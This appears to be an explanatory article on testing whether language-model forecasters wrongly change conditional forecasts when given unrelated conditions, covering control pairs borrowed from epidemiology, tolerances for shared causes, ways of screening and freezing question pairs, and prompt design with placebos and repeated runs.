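# Do language models see links between unrelated forecasting questions? Control pairs and the measurement of false sensitivity

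## What does it mean for a model to link two unrelated questions?

Forecasting means assigning a probability to a future event and judging that probability against what happens. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), the leading large language models with access to search match the consensus of prediction markets. People who use these forecasts often also want to know how a forecast would change if some other event happened first, so they tell the model to assume that event and ask again.

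If the two events are unrelated, the model's answer should not change. Unrelated questions are a convenient test because the right amount of change is close enough to zero that nobody has to wait for an outcome or know the subject well. A model that changes its answer anyway is treating the questions as linked, which casts doubt on its answers in the cases people care about, where nobody knows how much the answer should change.

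### Forecasting questions and how models answer them

*ForecastBench* (2024), a benchmark for AI forecasters, uses "forecasting question" to mean one that asks for a probabilistic prediction of a future event. The simplest kind resolves Yes or No. The question writer sets resolution criteria in advance to determine the answer, which can depend on small details. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a question on whether Nigeria's university lecturers' union would declare a nationwide strike of at least seven consecutive days between 15 October and 31 December 2025. The union was already on strike on 15 October, but that strike had begun on the 13th, and the criteria excluded any that started before the 15th. No later strike qualified, so the question resolved No.

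A language model can answer a forecasting question from a single prompt. The prompt in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) has slots for the question, its background, the resolution criteria, the expected answer type and summaries of news articles that a search system has retrieved. The model reasons in writing, then gives an answer and a probability. Most current systems are agents, in which the model runs its own searches and reads pages in a loop. The agents that Liptay and colleagues ran typically made 10 to 20 tool calls and read 5 to 20 pages in full, which took five or six minutes. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), the model also keeps a probability and notes on the evidence, which it rewrites at each step of the loop.

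On the strike question, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 first counted the strike already under way as a Yes. Two steps later it corrected itself on the start date and looked for signs of a follow-up strike. It put heavy weight on the union president's threat that the next phase would be "total", and ended at 72%. A second run gave 75%. A stronger forecaster that Liptay and colleagues built gave 30%.

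The Brier score grades these answers. For a forecast *f* and an outcome *o*, which is 1 for Yes and 0 for No, the score is (*f* − *o*)². For an outcome of No, the 72% forecast scores 0.72² = 0.518 and the 30% forecast scores 0.30² = 0.09. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 0.5 gets 0.25. The score for a set of questions is the average of the individual scores (*AIA Forecaster*, 2025). The rule is strictly proper, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the probability it holds. Some researchers sum the squared errors over every answer option (*Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events*, 2024), which gives a scale from 0 to 2. A Yes-or-No forecast scores twice as much on that scale, so it helps to check which one a paper uses before comparing scores.

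FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents, tested models between June and August 2026 on 2,015 yes-or-no questions. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.116, and GPT-6 Astra scored 0.137 at a low effort setting.

### Conditional forecasts and independence

This example uses invented numbers. The target question, A, is "Will Brazil's central bank cut its policy rate at its June 2027 meeting?" The condition, B, is "Will a Nordic country win the 2027 Eurovision Song Contest?" With only A in the prompt, a model answers 0.30, which is its unconditional forecast, P(A). It answers 0.38 when the prompt adds the assumption that a Nordic country wins, and 0.27 when the added assumption is that none does. These two answers are its conditional forecasts, P(A|B) and P(A|not B), where the vertical bar means "given".

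Probability theory defines P(A|B) as P(A and B) divided by P(B). Two events are independent when P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B), which makes P(A|B) equal to P(A). P(A and not B) is then P(A) × (1 − P(B)), and dividing by 1 − P(B) shows that P(A|not B) also equals P(A). The branch gap, P(A|B) − P(A|not B), is therefore zero for independent events, as long as B is neither certain nor impossible. In the example, the gap is 0.11.

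For forecasting, two questions are linked if learning the answer to one would give a well-informed person a reason to revise their forecast for the other. Nobody can prove that a song contest in May has no bearing on a rate decision in June, and a language model could easily invent a chain of events connecting them. But the contest result gives no reason to revise the probability of a cut, or so little that no sensible forecaster would bother, so the right revision is in practice zero.

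A single gap of 11 points doesn't show that the model links the two questions either, because language models generate answers with some randomness and the same prompt can produce different numbers. Liptay and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 agent eight times on each of 200 hard questions, and on 38% of them its answers fell on both sides of 50%. False sensitivity is movement on unrelated questions beyond what this random variation explains, so establishing it requires repeated answers over many pairs. There is some reason to expect it, since Andrews and Sarkar (2026) found in *Dutch Books for Language Models* that irrelevant details can make a model's probabilities ten times as incoherent.

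Ordinary accuracy scores are poor at detecting this fault. Suppose the true probability of a cut is 0.30. A forecaster who answers *f* when the true probability is *p* has an expected Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)². The first term, 0.21 here, is unavoidable. Answering 0.38 adds 0.0064. The benchmark of Liptay and colleagues, with its 1,417 questions, can detect differences of about 0.004, so an error of this size on every question would be only just visible. On a single question, the worse forecast may even score better by chance. If the bank does cut, 0.38 gets a score of 0.384, which is better than the 0.49 for a forecast of 0.30.

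### Faults with a similar look

Much of the literature on "spurious correlation" in machine learning concerns classifiers that rely on shortcuts. If nearly every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, a classifier may learn to detect grass, and it will then miss a cow on a beach. That fault depends on a pattern in the training data, whereas no one supposes that Nordic victories and Brazilian rate cuts go together in a language model's training data.

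The shortcut research closest to the Eurovision case is probably *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), which varies cues that should make no difference to a physics problem and records the largest resulting fall in the log-probability of the correct answer. When the cue was an irrelevant variable, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct crossed the threshold of 0.5 nats on 12 of 35 families of problems, meaning that the probability it gave to the correct answer fell by at least 39%. As in the Eurovision case, the model responded to irrelevant material, but each physics problem has a certified answer to check the model against. A forecast of 0.38 is not obviously wrong by itself, so the problem shows up only when the forecast is compared with the one in the other branch.

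"Correlated errors" usually means that different models go wrong on the same questions, whereas false sensitivity is a link between two unrelated questions inside one model. Liptay and colleagues found that the mean of four agents scored 0.125, better than the 0.130 of the best single agent, but averaging helps in this way only to the extent that the agents' errors differ. *Diverse by Reasoning* (2026) therefore groups models by how similar their written reasoning is before building a crowd from them. Different models can also share the same false sensitivity. If every model in a crowd raises its forecast of a Brazilian cut after a Nordic win, the average rises too.

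People also mistake real correlations for causes. If the Eurovision question were replaced with "Will Mexico's central bank cut its rate in the first half of 2027?", the branch gap should be above zero. Mexico's decision hardly affects Brazil's, but both banks watch American interest rates, so a Mexican cut is some evidence for a Brazilian one. A model that produces such a gap is correct. Someone who then lobbied the Mexican bank in the hope of cheaper credit in São Paulo would be mistaking the correlation for a cause. The Eurovision question differs because it has no correlation with Brazil's decision.

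### The negative control

Laboratory scientists routinely check whether a procedure produces spurious results by running it without the key ingredient or by measuring something the treatment cannot affect. If an effect still appears, something other than the treatment produced it. Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen (2010), in *Negative Controls*, brought this practice to epidemiology to check observational studies, in which researchers do not assign treatments. Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, credit them with popularising the term "negative control" in epidemiology and trace the reasoning back to Bradford Hill's criterion of specificity.

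Suppose, for example, that old people who get a flu vaccine die less often over the winter than those who don't. The vaccine may be protecting them, or frail people may be less likely to get vaccinated. To check, the researcher repeats the analysis with an outcome that a flu vaccine cannot prevent, such as hospital admission for an injury. If the vaccinated are also admitted for injuries less often, the groups differed from the start, and some of the apparent protection against death is probably not due to the vaccine.

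According to Bots and colleagues' summary, Lipsitch and colleagues set two requirements for a negative control. It must have no causal connection with the exposure under study (or with the outcome, if the control replaces the exposure). It must also be open to the same biases as the real comparison. Injuries qualify because frailty leads to both falls and deaths from flu.

The equivalent in forecasting is a control pair, meaning a target question and a condition that tell us almost nothing about each other. A control pair should be subject to the same biases as the pairs of interest, so it should use the same prompt, equally careful wording and an equally serious condition. Asking a model to assume that the moon is made of cheese would be a poor control, since the model may treat an obvious joke differently from a serious hypothesis.

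The requirement of no causal connection must be stricter for forecasting than for epidemiology. An epidemiologist uses a negative control to detect hidden common causes, but in a conditional forecast a common cause is a good reason for a gap, as with the two central banks. The two questions in a control pair must therefore share no important common cause, and neither event may directly affect the other. The bias that control pairs share with real pairs must come from the wording of the prompt and the model's tendencies.

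Epidemiologists have also learned to distrust a null result from a negative control, because the study may have been too small or two biases may have cancelled each other. Bots and colleagues want researchers to define in advance what they will count as null. They cite a review of 184 papers in which only 4.3% explained why the control should share the bias of the main comparison. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023) warn in *Negative controls* that the method may lack both specificity and sensitivity for the bias it is meant to find. One remedy is to add positive controls, which are questions with a known positive answer. *Method Validity*, OHDSI's guide for researchers who work with health records, uses them alongside negative controls for this reason. The forecasting counterpart is a pair of questions with a known link, where the model should change its forecast. These pairs can identify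 a useless model that passes every negative control because it never changes its forecasts.

The closest existing test in forecasting uses numerical series. *What If TSF* (2026) is a benchmark in which models extend a series of numbers using a written scenario. It includes scenarios that are irrelevant to the series, to test whether the model avoids unnecessary revisions, and a neutral version with the same history and no scenario. Event questions with two branches are a different task, but there too an irrelevant condition should not change the forecast.

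### Who asks for conditional forecasts

Metaculus (2023), a public forecasting platform, introduced conditional pairs in February of that year. Users forecast a "child" question twice, once for each outcome of a "parent" question. In the launch example, the parent was whether Bing would reach 5% of the search market by March 2024, and the child was whether the market value of Alphabet, Google's owner, would fall below $1 trillion. The community forecast a 56% chance of that fall if Bing reached 5% and a 44% chance if it did not. Two people can agree on each question separately and still disagree about how the two are connected, and a conditional pair reveals this disagreement.

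Metaculus scores only the branch that happens, so half of all conditional forecasts are never checked against outcomes. The platform also asks for pairs with a likely and interesting relationship. This is sensible for a public website, but it leaves out unrelated pairs, where the answer to one question should not change the forecast for the other.

Researchers use conditional forecasts to decide which questions are worth asking. The Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 24 people, most of them experts on AI and existential risk, about the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100, then asked them to name plausible earlier events that could serve as indicators. The goal is to find cruxes, intermediate questions whose answers should change the main forecast, and to rank them by value of information, roughly how much uncertainty each answer would remove. Models now get similar requests.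 One prompt in *PROPHET* (2025), a forecasting benchmark, lists several events, labels one the most important, and asks for the probability of a Yes in light of it. The label is a fairly strong hint that the event should affect the forecast.

FutureSearch sells a conditional forecasting tool. According to its *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, the user supplies an outcome and a condition, and the system forecasts the outcome with the condition true and with it false. It produces both forecasts together, with one shared rationale, so that they do not diverge as two separate runs might. For conditions the user controls, such as how much to fund a project, the company directs people to a different function because those questions are causal.

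FutureSearch also tells users in its documentation that if the two branches come back nearly identical, the condition "does not actually bear on ...", and that this is "a real finding". That inference holds only if the tool reliably returns near-identical branches for irrelevant conditions and rarely does so for relevant ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it returns them for 60 of 100 irrelevant conditions and 30 of 100 relevant ones. A user who tried all 200 would see 90 near-identical pairs, 30 of them for relevant conditions, and 110 gaps, 40 of them for irrelevant conditions. Forecasting the branches jointly removes some random drift between them, but it does not establish either rate, and the documentation gives no figures for them.

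FutureSearch's own benchmark could not have supplied those figures as of April 2026, because it did not yet include conditional questions. Liptay and colleagues at the company listed them as a natural addition to a future version and expected them to be significantly harder than ordinary questions.

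## How are pairs of unrelated questions found and checked?

A common objection to collecting unrelated questions is that no two events are perfectly independent, because wars, recessions and pandemics affect almost everything. In 2020, for example, the same pandemic led Brazil's central bank to cut its interest rate and the organisers of Eurovision to cancel the contest.

*EventConnector* (Lei, Yu and colleagues, 2026) plots the prices of two questions on the prediction market Polymarket, one on whether the cryptocurrency ether would reach $3,700 in July and the other on whether Elon Musk would speak at a Bitcoin conference. The questions' wording has little in common, but their prices tracked each other closely, perhaps because both followed the mood among crypto traders. *Topological Compression of Prediction Market Belief States for Event Forecasting* (2026) treats related markets in general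 as driven by a few hidden common factors.

The objection correctly rules out a link of exactly zero, but a test of false sensitivity can still work with small links if the tester knows how small they are. The tester therefore sets a tolerance before the test, equal to the largest branch gap that a weak real connection could justify, and counts only the movement beyond it.

### How much movement can a shared cause justify?

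Let L be a shared cause, such as a global recession, with probability λ. The target question A resolves Yes with probability a₁ if L happens and a₀ if it doesn't. For the condition B, these probabilities are b₁ and b₀. Assume that L is the only connection, so that for someone who already knows whether L happened, A and B are independent. Then:

P(A) = λa₁ + (1 − λ)a₀

P(B) = λb₁ + (1 − λ)b₀

P(A and B) = λa₁b₁ + (1 − λ)a₀b₀

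Subtracting P(A) × P(B) from P(A and B) leaves λ(1 − λ)(a₁ − a₀)(b₁ − b₀). Dividing that by P(B) gives the distance the condition should move the forecast:

P(A|B) − P(A) = λ(1 − λ)(a₁ − a₀)(b₁ − b₀) / P(B)

If B does not happen, the forecast should move the other way, by the same numerator divided by 1 − P(B). The branch gap is therefore that numerator divided by P(B) × (1 − P(B)).

In an invented example, L has a probability of 0.1 and raises the probability of A from 0.25 to 0.35 and that of B from 0.5 to 0.6. P(B) is then 0.51, and the justified shift is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.51 = 0.0018, or about 0.2 percentage points. The branch gap is about 0.4 points. Both are small because B is evidence about A only through L. Learning that B happened raises the probability of L only from 10% to 11.8%, and L raises the probability of A by only 10 points.

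The forecast for A should change more when B is rare. If L raises the probability of B from 0.02 to 0.12 instead, learning that B happened raises the probability of L from 10% to 40%, and the forecast for A should rise by 3 points. A strong shared cause also justifies a larger gap between the branches. If L adds 30 points to the probabilities of both A and B, and B starts at 0.5, the gap is 3.3 points. Weak causes add up too. Five independent causes that each add 10 points to both probabilities would justify a gap of 1.8 points.

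These are all far smaller than the 11-point gap in the invented Eurovision example. To produce that gap with a 27% chance of a Nordic win, a shared cause of probability 0.1 would have to add about 49 points to the chances of both a Brazilian rate cut and a Nordic win. The tester can take the worst shared cause anyone can name, put in pessimistic values and round up the result. For most pairs from distant fields, an allowance of 2 points should be more than enough.

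The formula deals with one named cause at a time. In *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events*, Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues (2023) give a condition that covers all other events at once. They study how a contest can pick out the best forecaster. Earlier proofs assumed that the events in the contest were independent, and they replace that assumption with (b, c)-block correlation (the block size b is unrelated to b₁ and b₀ above). Each event has a block of at most b events that may influence it by any amount. Learning the outcomes of all the events outside the block, in any combination, must change the event's probability by less than c.

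The paper uses American congressional races as an example. Races in the same state share ballot measures and local candidates, so each state forms a block. National turnout still links races in New York and Los Angeles, and c has to account for this remaining dependence between blocks.

For a control pair, the condition must come from outside the target question's block. Each branch then lies within c of the unconditional forecast, so the branch gap must be below 2c. This standard is demanding because it limits the combined effect of all outside events, whereas the model is told the outcome of only one. In another example, a set of events all have the same probability, which is equally likely to be 1/4 or 3/4. Learning that one of them happened should move the forecast for another from 0.5 to 0.625, while learning the outcomes of many can move it almost to 0.25 or 0.75. The definition doesn't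 show how to find the blocks, so somebody still has to judge which events belong together.

### Drawing and matching the questions

The tester draws a pool of questions, matches them by date and base rate, and screens the resulting pairs for relatedness. The tester then checks the remaining pairs by hand, records the reason for keeping each one, and freezes the set before any model answers the questions.

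Question pools are easy to find. In 2024 *ForecastBench* had 6,435 questions and counted 6.18 million possible pairs within single sources. About 84% of those pairs join two questions from ACLED, a database of conflict and protest, which is a poor source of unrelated events. Pairing questions across sources would add about 14.5 million pairs. According to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, the benchmark now releases 500 new questions every two weeks. Half come from data series, and the benchmark asks about each series at up to eight dates. Versions of a question that differ only in date can depend on each other, so the pool should keep only one.

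Language models can also write the pool of questions. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues at FutureSearch (2026) gave agents 2,500 seed texts, mostly news articles. The agents produced 14,073 questions, of which 1,499 remained after filtering and removing duplicates. These fell into 12 topics, with 22.5% under regulatory and policy actions. Given the published topic shares, about one in eight random pairs would share a topic. Some other pairs would come from different but linked topics, such as Gaza diplomacy and Iran's nuclear programme, so randomly drawn pairs still need to be checked for links.

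Control pairs don't need outcomes, so the tester can use questions that are still open. This avoids a problem with resolved questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes how the fact that a question has resolved can reveal its answer. Suppose a set of resolved questions from 2025 includes one written in 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question has already resolved, the answer must be No. The paper reports that at least 3.8% of one widely used dataset had resolved early in this way. A model that can recall or deduce the answer to the target question has no reason to change its forecast under any condition, so it would pass the control test for the wrong reason.

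In *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025) looked for linked markets on Polymarket and compared only those with the same topic and end date, since markets about one event usually end together. Someone building control pairs can do the opposite and avoid pairing questions that resolve on the same day. The condition should also resolve before the target question, as it does in most real requests for conditional forecasts, and the gap between the two dates should be similar in control pairs and linked pairs.

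Matching base rates keeps the comparison fair. A forecast of 0.02 can fall by only 2 points, so a model may look steady on it because the forecast has little room to fall. Many natural questions lean towards No. Of those from Bosse and colleagues, 29.1% resolved Yes, close to the rate on Metaculus. Keeping the probabilities of target questions between roughly 0.2 and 0.8 leaves room for forecasts to move in both directions. The same range suits conditions, because a rare condition raises the tolerance.

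### Four screens for relatedness

Checking text similarity takes the least compute of the screening methods. An embedding model turns each question into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Bosse and colleagues grouped questions with a similarity of at least 0.85, out of a maximum of 1, then had a language model look for true duplicates in each group. Embeddings work well for finding duplicates, but duplicates are a small part of the problem.

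Lei and colleagues show that text similarity misses most of the links their own method finds. For 200 Polymarket questions, they compared the 20 nearest neighbours by text with the 20 picked by their method, which relies mainly on price movements. The average overlap, measured as the number of shared questions divided by the number in either set, was 0.016, and 70% of the questions had no overlap. Many of the neighbours by text were rewordings of each other, with only 4.8 distinct questions among the 20. A tester who removes pairs with similar texts would therefore keep nearly all the pairs whose prices move together. The tester would also lose unlinked pairs that share a vocabulary, which may be the most revealing ones to test.

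Topic labels have a similar weakness. Saguillo and colleagues used embeddings to assign each market to one of seven topics, then checked 100 labels by hand and found that 92% were right. Some weather markets, for example, were labeled "Twitter". At that accuracy, there is roughly a 15% chance that at least one question in a pair has the wrong label.

A language model can score relatedness directly. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) needed related pairs so that they could combine two questions without producing something absurd. Their example of an absurd combination is SpaceX's value in 2030 given the growth of Sri Lanka's rice harvest by 2040. Their prompt to GPT-4o explains the project and gives an example of a combination worth asking about, a Trump victory in 2024 and American growth above 3.5%, because the victory might affect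 growth. It contrasts this with a Trump victory and a new men's deadlift record, which seem "wholly unrelated". The model has to give reasons why someone might care about the combination, then score it from 0, for one nobody would ever ask about, to 10, for one that might well appear on a forecasting site. For each type of consistency check, they scored 2,000 candidate pairs and kept the top 200.

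A tester could find control pairs by running the same prompt and keeping the lowest-scoring pairs. Asking for reasons before the score helps, because any low score then follows an attempt to find a connection. But the score measures whether a combination is worth asking about, not whether the questions are independent. Two linked questions on a dull subject could score low, and two famous but unconnected ones could score high. It would be better to ask whether learning the answer to one question would change a well-informed person's forecast of the other, by how many points, and through what chain of events.

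The wording of the check matters because "related" and "independent" have several meanings. Bosse and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate random pairs within each topic from 1 to 4, and it placed 70% in the category for completely different entities or events. Questions about different entities can still be linked, as interest rate decisions in Brazil and Mexico are. Saguillo and colleagues used a logical definition, under which two markets are independent if every combination of their outcomes is possible. A model examined 46,360 pairs of markets on the American election of November 2024 and classed 40,057 as independent. All these markets concerned the same election day, and many must have moved together. Most of the pairs that the model wrongly classed as dependent either had a weaker connection, such as that between one swing state and the national result, or involved different election outcomes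 that it had confused. A tester who used the 40,057 pairs as controls would therefore include many that are linked.

People can recognise chains of events that no similarity score would detect, but they also see connections that don't exist. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* summarises psychological research showing that people overestimate the connection between separate events just because the coincidence was memorable.

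The 2026 paper adapts those experiments to language models. In screening, imagining a link does less harm than missing one, because it only removes a usable pair, while a missed link puts a pair of related questions into the test.

Market prices provide evidence beyond the question text. If two markets are linked, news that moves one should often move the other. But short price series often correlate by chance. Lei and colleagues connect two questions if the correlation between their daily prices is above 0.7 or below −0.7 in any seven-day window. Two unrelated series of seven random numbers meet that threshold about 8% of the time, so over ten separate windows more than half of all unrelated pairs would meet it at least once. Real prices drift, which makes chance correlations even more common. The rule does little harm in their work, which aims to find useful training data for forecasting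 prices, but as a screen for control pairs it would reject far too many unrelated pairs.

A market in combinations of events would be a more direct check. *ParlayMarket* (2026) proposes an automated way to price contracts that pay out only if several events all happen. If A trades at 0.30 and B at 0.27 (invented prices), independence implies a price of 0.081 for both together. But an error of one cent in the joint price changes the implied P(A|B) by 3.7 percentage points, which is more than the whole tolerance.

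### Linked markets against unlinked ones

In *Agentic AI for Clustering and Relationship Discovery in Prediction Markets*, Capponi, Gliozzo and Zhu (2027) made the largest comparison of linked and unlinked questions so far. They used 30.3 million trades on the exchange Kalshi from February to September 2026. They sorted each month's markets into topics and gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the questions and resolution rules, but not the prices, for up to ten markets from one topic at a time. The model proposed links between markets, each with a direction, a strength and a written reason.

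For every linked pair, they kept one market as an anchor and chose up to three others from the same topic with no recorded link to it. These controls resembled the anchor's linked partner in average price, trading activity and volatility during the first week of the month. They kept the controls fixed for the rest of the month and measured how price changes correlated over that period, using the same times for the linked and control pairs.

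Over three-hour intervals, the average correlation in the proposed direction was 0.045 for linked pairs and −0.026 for controls. This difference of 0.071 rose to 0.107 for links that the model had rated medium or strong. But when direction was ignored, the correlations were almost the same size, at 0.193 for linked pairs and 0.185 for controls. Short, noisy series produce sizeable correlations whether or not a link exists, so a cut-off on the size of the correlation can't separate control pairs from linked ones.

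The controls are also weaker than the label "unlinked" implies, because for most pairs it means only that the model was never shown the two markets together. In February, 6,880 markets fell into 41 topics, or about 168 per topic, and in a topic of that size a market shares its batch with only nine others. Capponi and colleagues acknowledge that real links may remain among the controls. Because few markets traded enough, only 928 of the 5,667 monthly links had enough price data for at least one of the main comparisons. The researchers call the results exploratory because they tried 1,344 combinations of settings. After correction for that search, none of the results covering all eight months remained significant at the usual 5% level.

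The same method of matching on measured features and choosing the controls before measuring the result would work just as well for control pairs, with forecasts in place of prices.

### When a model chooses the pairs

Using a language model to screen the pairs makes the test circular, because the screen can remove the pairs that the tested model gets wrong. In an invented example, a model falsely links 100 of 1,000 unrelated pairs. If the same model screens the pairs first, it might reject 80 of those 100 as related, along with 20 of the other 900. It would then falsely link 20 of the remaining 900 pairs, and its measured failure rate would drop from 10% to 2.2%.

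The screen may make errors in the other direction too. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) concludes that language models rely partly on how closely words are related in meaning when assigning probabilities to words. A screener that did the same would tend to reject unlinked questions with similar vocabulary and pass linked questions with different vocabulary.

Using a second model only partly solves the problem, because both models may well find the same false link. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that in simulated prediction markets with ten model agents, all the agents were right together or wrong together far more often than they would have been if their errors were independent.

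The tester should have a model score the pairs for relatedness, but the model should not decide which ones to keep. People who haven't seen the scores should judge a random sample drawn from every part of the score range, including pairs the model calls related. Pairs that the model calls related but people judge unrelated are valuable, and the tester should report results on them separately. The tester should also choose some pairs without using the model, which is easiest when the condition is random by design.

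### Checking by hand and freezing the set

Checking a pair by hand works best when the checkers try to find a link between the two questions. Two people, working separately, each write down the most plausible route from one event to the other and the most plausible cause of both. Elections deserve particular attention because two questions that look distant, such as one on tariffs and one on vaccine policy, may both depend on the same vote. Paleka, Goel and colleagues point out that someone in 2023 forecasting American politics in 2025 could guess the next president and base every other forecast on that guess.

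A reviewer who finds a route should estimate its effect before deciding whether to reject the pair. For the Eurovision pair, a reviewer might name a global recession and give it a 5% probability. The recession might add 20 percentage points to the chance of a Brazilian cut and, through some effect on voting, 2 points to the chance of a Nordic win. With a Nordic win at 27%, the formula gives a branch gap of 0.1 points, so the reviewer keeps the pair. These numbers are guesses, but stating them lets other people dispute them. The reviewer should reject any pair in which one event could directly affect the other by more than a trivial amount.

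The record for each pair should include both questions in full, their resolution dates and base rates, any screening scores, the best link that anyone proposed, the tolerance, and the reason for keeping the pair. It should also be dated, because later news can link the questions. A pair would probably remain usable if news about one question's subject merely mentioned the other's, but a pair about two countries' central banks would have to be dropped if the European Union made a trade deal depend on both banks. The rule for dropping such pairs must be set before the test.

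Freezing the set means publishing it, or depositing a dated copy, before any tested model answers. Otherwise, a tester who sees a large gap can always find some link to explain it and remove the pair, while a tester hoping for a dramatic result can dismiss a link and keep the pair.

### A ladder of pairs

No type of pair is both certain to be unrelated and hard for a model to recognise as unrelated. A good set therefore contains several types, from conditions that are random by design to conditions with a known effect. The table uses the same target question where possible, which keeps the wording, date and base rate constant.

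| Type of pair | Target question | Condition | Correct branch gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent by construction | Will Brazil's central bank cut its rate in June 2027? | The first ball in a lottery draw on 1 May 2027 has an even number | Zero |
| Different fields | The same | A Nordic country wins Eurovision in 2027 | Within a small tolerance |
| Same field, no link | The same | Sweden's central bank announces a new banknote design by May 2027 | Within a small tolerance |
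| Linked | The same | Mexico's central bank cuts its rate in the first half of 2027 | Above zero |
| Linked by logic | Will Donald Trump leave office before 20 January 2029? | The Senate convicts him after impeachment before that date | Large, with a forecast of 1 if the condition holds |

Pairs that use a coin toss or a lottery draw as the condition are the most certain to be unrelated, because a random physical process decides the outcome. Once repeated answers have ruled out noise, a gap on these pairs must be false sensitivity. The condition should be about which ball is drawn, not whether anyone wins the jackpot, since that depends on how many people buy tickets, which may depend on the economy. The weakness of these pairs is that they are easy. A model may recognise a lottery number as irrelevant and still be swayed by a serious news event that is equally irrelevant.

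Pairs of questions from different fields look more like real requests. *ForecastBench* gives the example of whether the S&P 500 will reach a record high and whether Spain will win the next men's World Cup, and calls the two questions likely independent. The independence of such pairs is a judgement, so the tolerance applies.

Some pairs contain two questions from the same field, which share vocabulary and institutions but have no meaningful link. The questions about the Swedish banknote and the Brazilian rate cut, for example, both involve a central bank announcement. If a model changes its forecast on this pair but not on the Eurovision pair, the shared subject is a likely reason. Hidden links are also most common in same-field pairs, so these pairs need the most checking by hand.

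Linked pairs are the positive controls. *ForecastBench* contrasts its World Cup example with the S&P 500 and an American recession, which are strongly correlated, so a good forecast has to account for the link. For most linked pairs, the tester knows which way the forecast should move but not how far, though logic gives an exact answer for a few. Capponi and colleagues describe Kalshi markets on whether the House will impeach Trump, whether the Senate will convict him, and whether he will leave office early. Conviction entails leaving office, so the forecast for an early departure should be 1 if he is convicted. Impeachment is necessary for conviction but doesn't guarantee it, so the forecast for conviction should be 0 if he is not impeached and above 0 if he is.

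A set of only such clear cases would be too easy, because a model could get them all right by reading the resolution rules and still ignore a Mexican rate cut that should move its forecast by a few points. The linked pairs therefore need to include weak links as well as strong ones, ideally with some whose correct gap is only slightly above the tolerance for the control pairs.

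## How should the model be asked?

After freezing the set, the tester writes at least four prompts for each pair. One contains the target question alone, one adds the assumption that the condition happens, and one adds the assumption that it doesn't. The fourth adds placebo text, which is as long as the assumption but has no information about the target question. The tester sends each prompt several times, each time in a fresh conversation.

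For the Brazilian rate cut and Eurovision, all four prompts can contain this text:

> Today is 1 November 2026. Will Brazil's central bank cut its policy rate at its June 2027 meeting? The question resolves Yes if the bank announces a lower target rate at that meeting, and No otherwise. Do not use any tools. Reply only with the probability of Yes, as a percentage from 0 to 100.

They differ only in the sentence that follows the date. The answers in the table are invented.

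| Prompt | Sentence after the date | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | None | 30% |
| Condition true | Assume that a Nordic country wins the 2027 Eurovision Song Contest. | 38% |
| Condition false | Assume that no Nordic country wins the 2027 Eurovision Song Contest. | 27% |
| Placebo | Assume that some participating country wins the 2027 Eurovision Song Contest. | 33% |

Each added sentence has 11 words, and the two branches differ by only one word. The placebo has the same subject and form but adds almost nothing to what anyone would expect. Both the placebo and a Nordic win imply that the contest takes place, while "no Nordic country wins" would also be true if it were cancelled. A cancellation is unlikely enough to ignore here, but testers should look for such differences before they freeze the prompts.

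### What each comparison isolates

The branch gap is 11 points. The two branches are equally long, ask the model to assume something, and mention a song contest, so the effects of these features should largely cancel when the tester subtracts one answer from the other. Apart from random variation, the remaining difference is due to the condition's content, which is whether a Nordic country wins.

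The shift from the unconditional forecast is harder to interpret because any added text may cause it. The placebo alone raises the forecast by 3 points. Compared with the unconditional forecast, the forecast is 8 points higher given a Nordic win and 3 points lower given no Nordic win. Measured from the placebo, these shifts are 5 points up and 6 points down.

*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) uses the same cancellation to measure how models revise probabilities. Each test item has one sentence that makes a statement more likely and another that makes it less likely. The main measure is half the difference between the two revised answers, so the original answer cancels out.

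A model can fail the test even if its branch gap is zero. Suppose it answers 30% to the question alone and 36% in both branches. Adding an assumption about Eurovision has moved its answer by 6 points, although the answer is the same whoever wins. If the placebo also produces 36%, any assumption about Eurovision would probably have had this effect. If the placebo produces 30%, the model is reacting to the mention of Nordic countries. The tester should therefore report the shifts from the original answer as well as the gap between branches.

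The tester needs to send each prompt more than once to measure the noise floor. When Jhang sent the same prompts a second time, the two answers differed by an average of 9.6 points for Qwen3-8B and 7.7 for OLMo-2-7B, both small open models, and by 2.3 for OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol. With one run per prompt, a small model could easily produce the 11-point gap by chance. The tester should also send the prompts in random order, so that a change in the provider's service doesn't affect only one branch.

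### One conversation or several

The model should make each of the four forecasts in a separate conversation, even though a single conversation would cost less to run. A language model generates text from everything earlier in the conversation, so in a single conversation the first forecast would become part of the input for the second.

*Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data* (Robinson, 2026) measured this effect in simulated survey answers. Two models, Qwen3.8-27B and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, answered 19 questions on behalf of 2,000 people whose profiles came from the European Social Survey. Robinson requested answers for either one person or ten people at a time and kept the profiles, examples and questions the same. For each of the 171 pairs of questions, Robinson compared the correlation in the simulated answers with the correlation among real respondents.

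The average error in these correlations was 0.183 for Qwen and 0.187 for Llama with one person per request, and it rose to 0.278 and 0.415 with ten. Most of the extra error came from exaggerated links. The average correlation, ignoring sign, was 0.193 among real people, while in Llama's answers it was 0.355 with one person per request and 0.596 with ten.

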